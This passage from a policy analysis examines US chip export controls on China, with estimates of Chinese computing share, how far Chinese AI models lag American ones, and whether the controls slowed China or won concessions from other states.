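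Epoch AI's count by owner puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power lower still, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The count excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The world total was then equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, so earlier estimates of smuggled and rented chips can be added to the Chinese share.

| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
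|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally | about 1.05 million | 5% |
| Adding Epoch AI's median for smuggling | about 1.7 million | 9% |
| Adding ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips | about 2.7 million | 14% |

Close to two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies could use came from smuggling or renting. This complicates both the claim that exclusion gains leverage and the claim that it speeds up rivals. The controls leaked badly, but the leaks also show that domestic chips had not replaced American ones.

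Epoch AI found that the share Chinese companies own has fallen over time, even though the amount has grown. Nvidia's annual reports show a similar pattern. China and Hong Kong provided 26% of its revenue in the financial year ending in January 2022 and 13% three years later, but sales there more than doubled in dollars.

The controls are only partly responsible for China's loss of share, because American companies have also spent on data centres at a rate hardly anyone could have matched. China would probably have lost some share in an open market too.

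### How far Chinese models lag behind

China has kept up much better in models than in chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's best models trailed the American frontier by four to fourteen months from 2023 to the end of 2025. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the 2026 lag in the same range.

| Chinese model | Developer | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
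| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek | About eight months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Zhipu, also called Z.ai | About six months overall, four in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot | About six months in hacking |

The first figure comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. The second follows from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The third comes from a joint American and British assessment.

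Press reports often give the US-China AI gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. When CAISI gave both models the same difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On rewriting software in a different programming language, they scored 42% and 80%. All good models score near the top on an easy test, so a falling percentage may mean that the test has become too easy.

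Measuring the lag in months also has a weakness, because the lag is usually counted from release dates and American developers have stronger models that they haven't released.

China can be only six to eight months behind with perhaps a seventh of the computing power partly because training one very good model takes a small fraction of a country's chips. Most of the rest serve customers, and the gap is wider there. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Low prices and free models must explain some of that difference.

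Copying may also help explain why Chinese models lag American ones by so little. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher action against Chinese models, so it has a reason to stress this, but American developers have made the same complaint. If the committee is right, the short lag is not a sign that exclusion made Chinese developers self-sufficient.

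The lag may now grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying. A nine-month lag would still be within the range of the past few years.

### Whether chip restrictions pushed states towards WAICO

If exclusion creates rival groupings, states that needed American licences for advanced chips should have been more likely than others to join WAICO in July 2026. A simple count gives a first test of this. The Diffusion Rule still required licences worldwide on paper, but BIS had stopped enforcing it. In practice, the October 2023 requirement applied. It covered about 45 states, chiefly those under American arms embargoes and those that BIS lists for national-security or missile concerns.

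Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July, AsiaOne reported, and China's foreign ministry counts 38 founders, including later signatories. Published accounts name 22 of them. Fifteen of the 22 needed licences: Belarus, China, Cuba, Georgia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela and Vietnam. Brazil, Brunei, Dominica, Indonesia, Serbia, Tanzania and Togo did not. No published account names the other 16, so the number of founders that needed licences could be anywhere from 15 to 31.

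| | If none of the other 16 founders needed licences | If all 16 did |
|---|---|---|
| Founders that needed licences | 15 of 38 (39%) | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| Other UN members that needed licences | about 30 of 155 (19%) | about 14 of 155 (9%) |

Even at the low end, founders were about twice as likely as other countries to need licences. BIS sometimes moves countries between its lists, but one or two changes wouldn't alter this finding.

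The count doesn't prove that the licence requirement caused any country to sign. Washington restricts chips for Russia, Iran and Cuba because of older disputes that would have drawn them to a Chinese-led body anyway. Central Asia borders China and trades heavily with it, so its governments had other reasons to join. Many of the poorer founders buy so few advanced chips that they may never have noticed the requirement.

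Comparing neighbours removes some of these differences. In South-east Asia, two of the four states that needed licences are known to have signed, compared with two of the seven that did not need them. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to mean much, and it could disappear once the five or so Asian founders still unnamed, counting the late-July signatories, are identified.

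Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO four months before BIS restricted their chip imports. A count made today of states that exclusion pushed toward China would wrongly include both.

### Whether controls buy time or protect a market

China's model releases last summer revived the argument in Washington. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described AI policy as at a crossroads. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a detailed case for controls in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

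McGuire accepts that China is not falling further behind, but he thinks it holds its position by becoming more dependent on American technology. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and most of the chips able to run the model are American too. Copying gives a developer only part of what it needs, so McGuire would cut off the computing power required for the rest.

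Time matters in this argument because new models bring new dangers. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If Chinese developers release one that can hack as well as Mythos, companies will need to have repaired their software by then, and a six-month head start would be useful for making those repairs.

Critics reply that the controls that gain Washington this time also keep pushing rivals to improve. René Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, says controls force other countries' technology to "grow up". The China analyst Dan Wang concluded in early 2025 that American restrictions had, on balance, accelerated Chinese innovation. In this argument, the controls shield Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition at home, where they improve with practice until they can sell their chips abroad. The 2007 study gives this some support, since the affected firms' patenting stayed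 higher for years.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that Huawei can't take full advantage of a protected market because controls on chipmaking tools stop it from producing enough chips. It also argues that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips even if Nvidia's were on sale, for instance by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure.

Beijing's rationing of the H200 in 2026 supports the second answer, at least for now, but it doesn't show that Beijing would always have rationed the chips. Before the controls, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, and the government subsidised local rivals without shutting Nvidia out. Beijing had long pursued self-reliance, but it began turning away the best Nvidia chips available to it only after several years of American bans and reversals.

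The first answer is stronger, since Huawei is short of memory chips rather than orders. For the next two years or so, controls probably hurt China more than they help it. After that, the answer depends on how quickly China can replace foreign tools, and the studies of 2007 can't settle that.

The dispute is also about two controls with different effects. Refusing to sell chips creates demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell chipmaking tools limits how many China can make. A government worried mainly about giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market could sell the chips and withhold the tools. Washington tried roughly that with the H20 and H200, but by then Beijing no longer wanted to buy many.

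### Slowing a rival and changing its policy

The studies above examine whether exclusion can slow a rival. None measures whether it gives the excluding states leverage to win concessions, so the only evidence on that question is a handful of cases.

| Who conceded | What they conceded | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| G42, United Arab Emirates | Gave up Chinese hardware and shareholdings; offered to monitor its chips | American investment and chip licences |
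| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Ruled out buying from Huawei | Chip licences |
| Malaysia | Permits for re-exporting American chips; a promise to match some US trade restrictions | A trade agreement, but also a new licence requirement |
| China | No known change of policy in return for chips | Offers of the H20 and H200 |

The Emirati case is the clearest, because the company made a costly change and its chief executive said the reason was access to American partners. Malaysia was also bargaining over tariffs, so chips may have had little to do with its promises.

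Most of these concessions concern who supplies the chips, where they go and who may use them. None of the three states left BRICS or cut its wider trade with China. In return for access, Washington seems to have gained little beyond control over the chips, though that may be all it wanted.

The United States has gained even less from export controls on China. The truce over minerals mostly restored the earlier situation, because the controls Beijing suspended were ones it had introduced only after the United States issued the Affiliates Rule.

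The two kinds of leverage also conflict. To win a concession from Beijing, Washington has to be willing to supply the chips in return, and supplying them gives up some of the delay. Officials whose priority is slowing China therefore have little to offer it. A deal also requires persuading Beijing that the chips will keep coming, which has become harder with every reversal since 2022.
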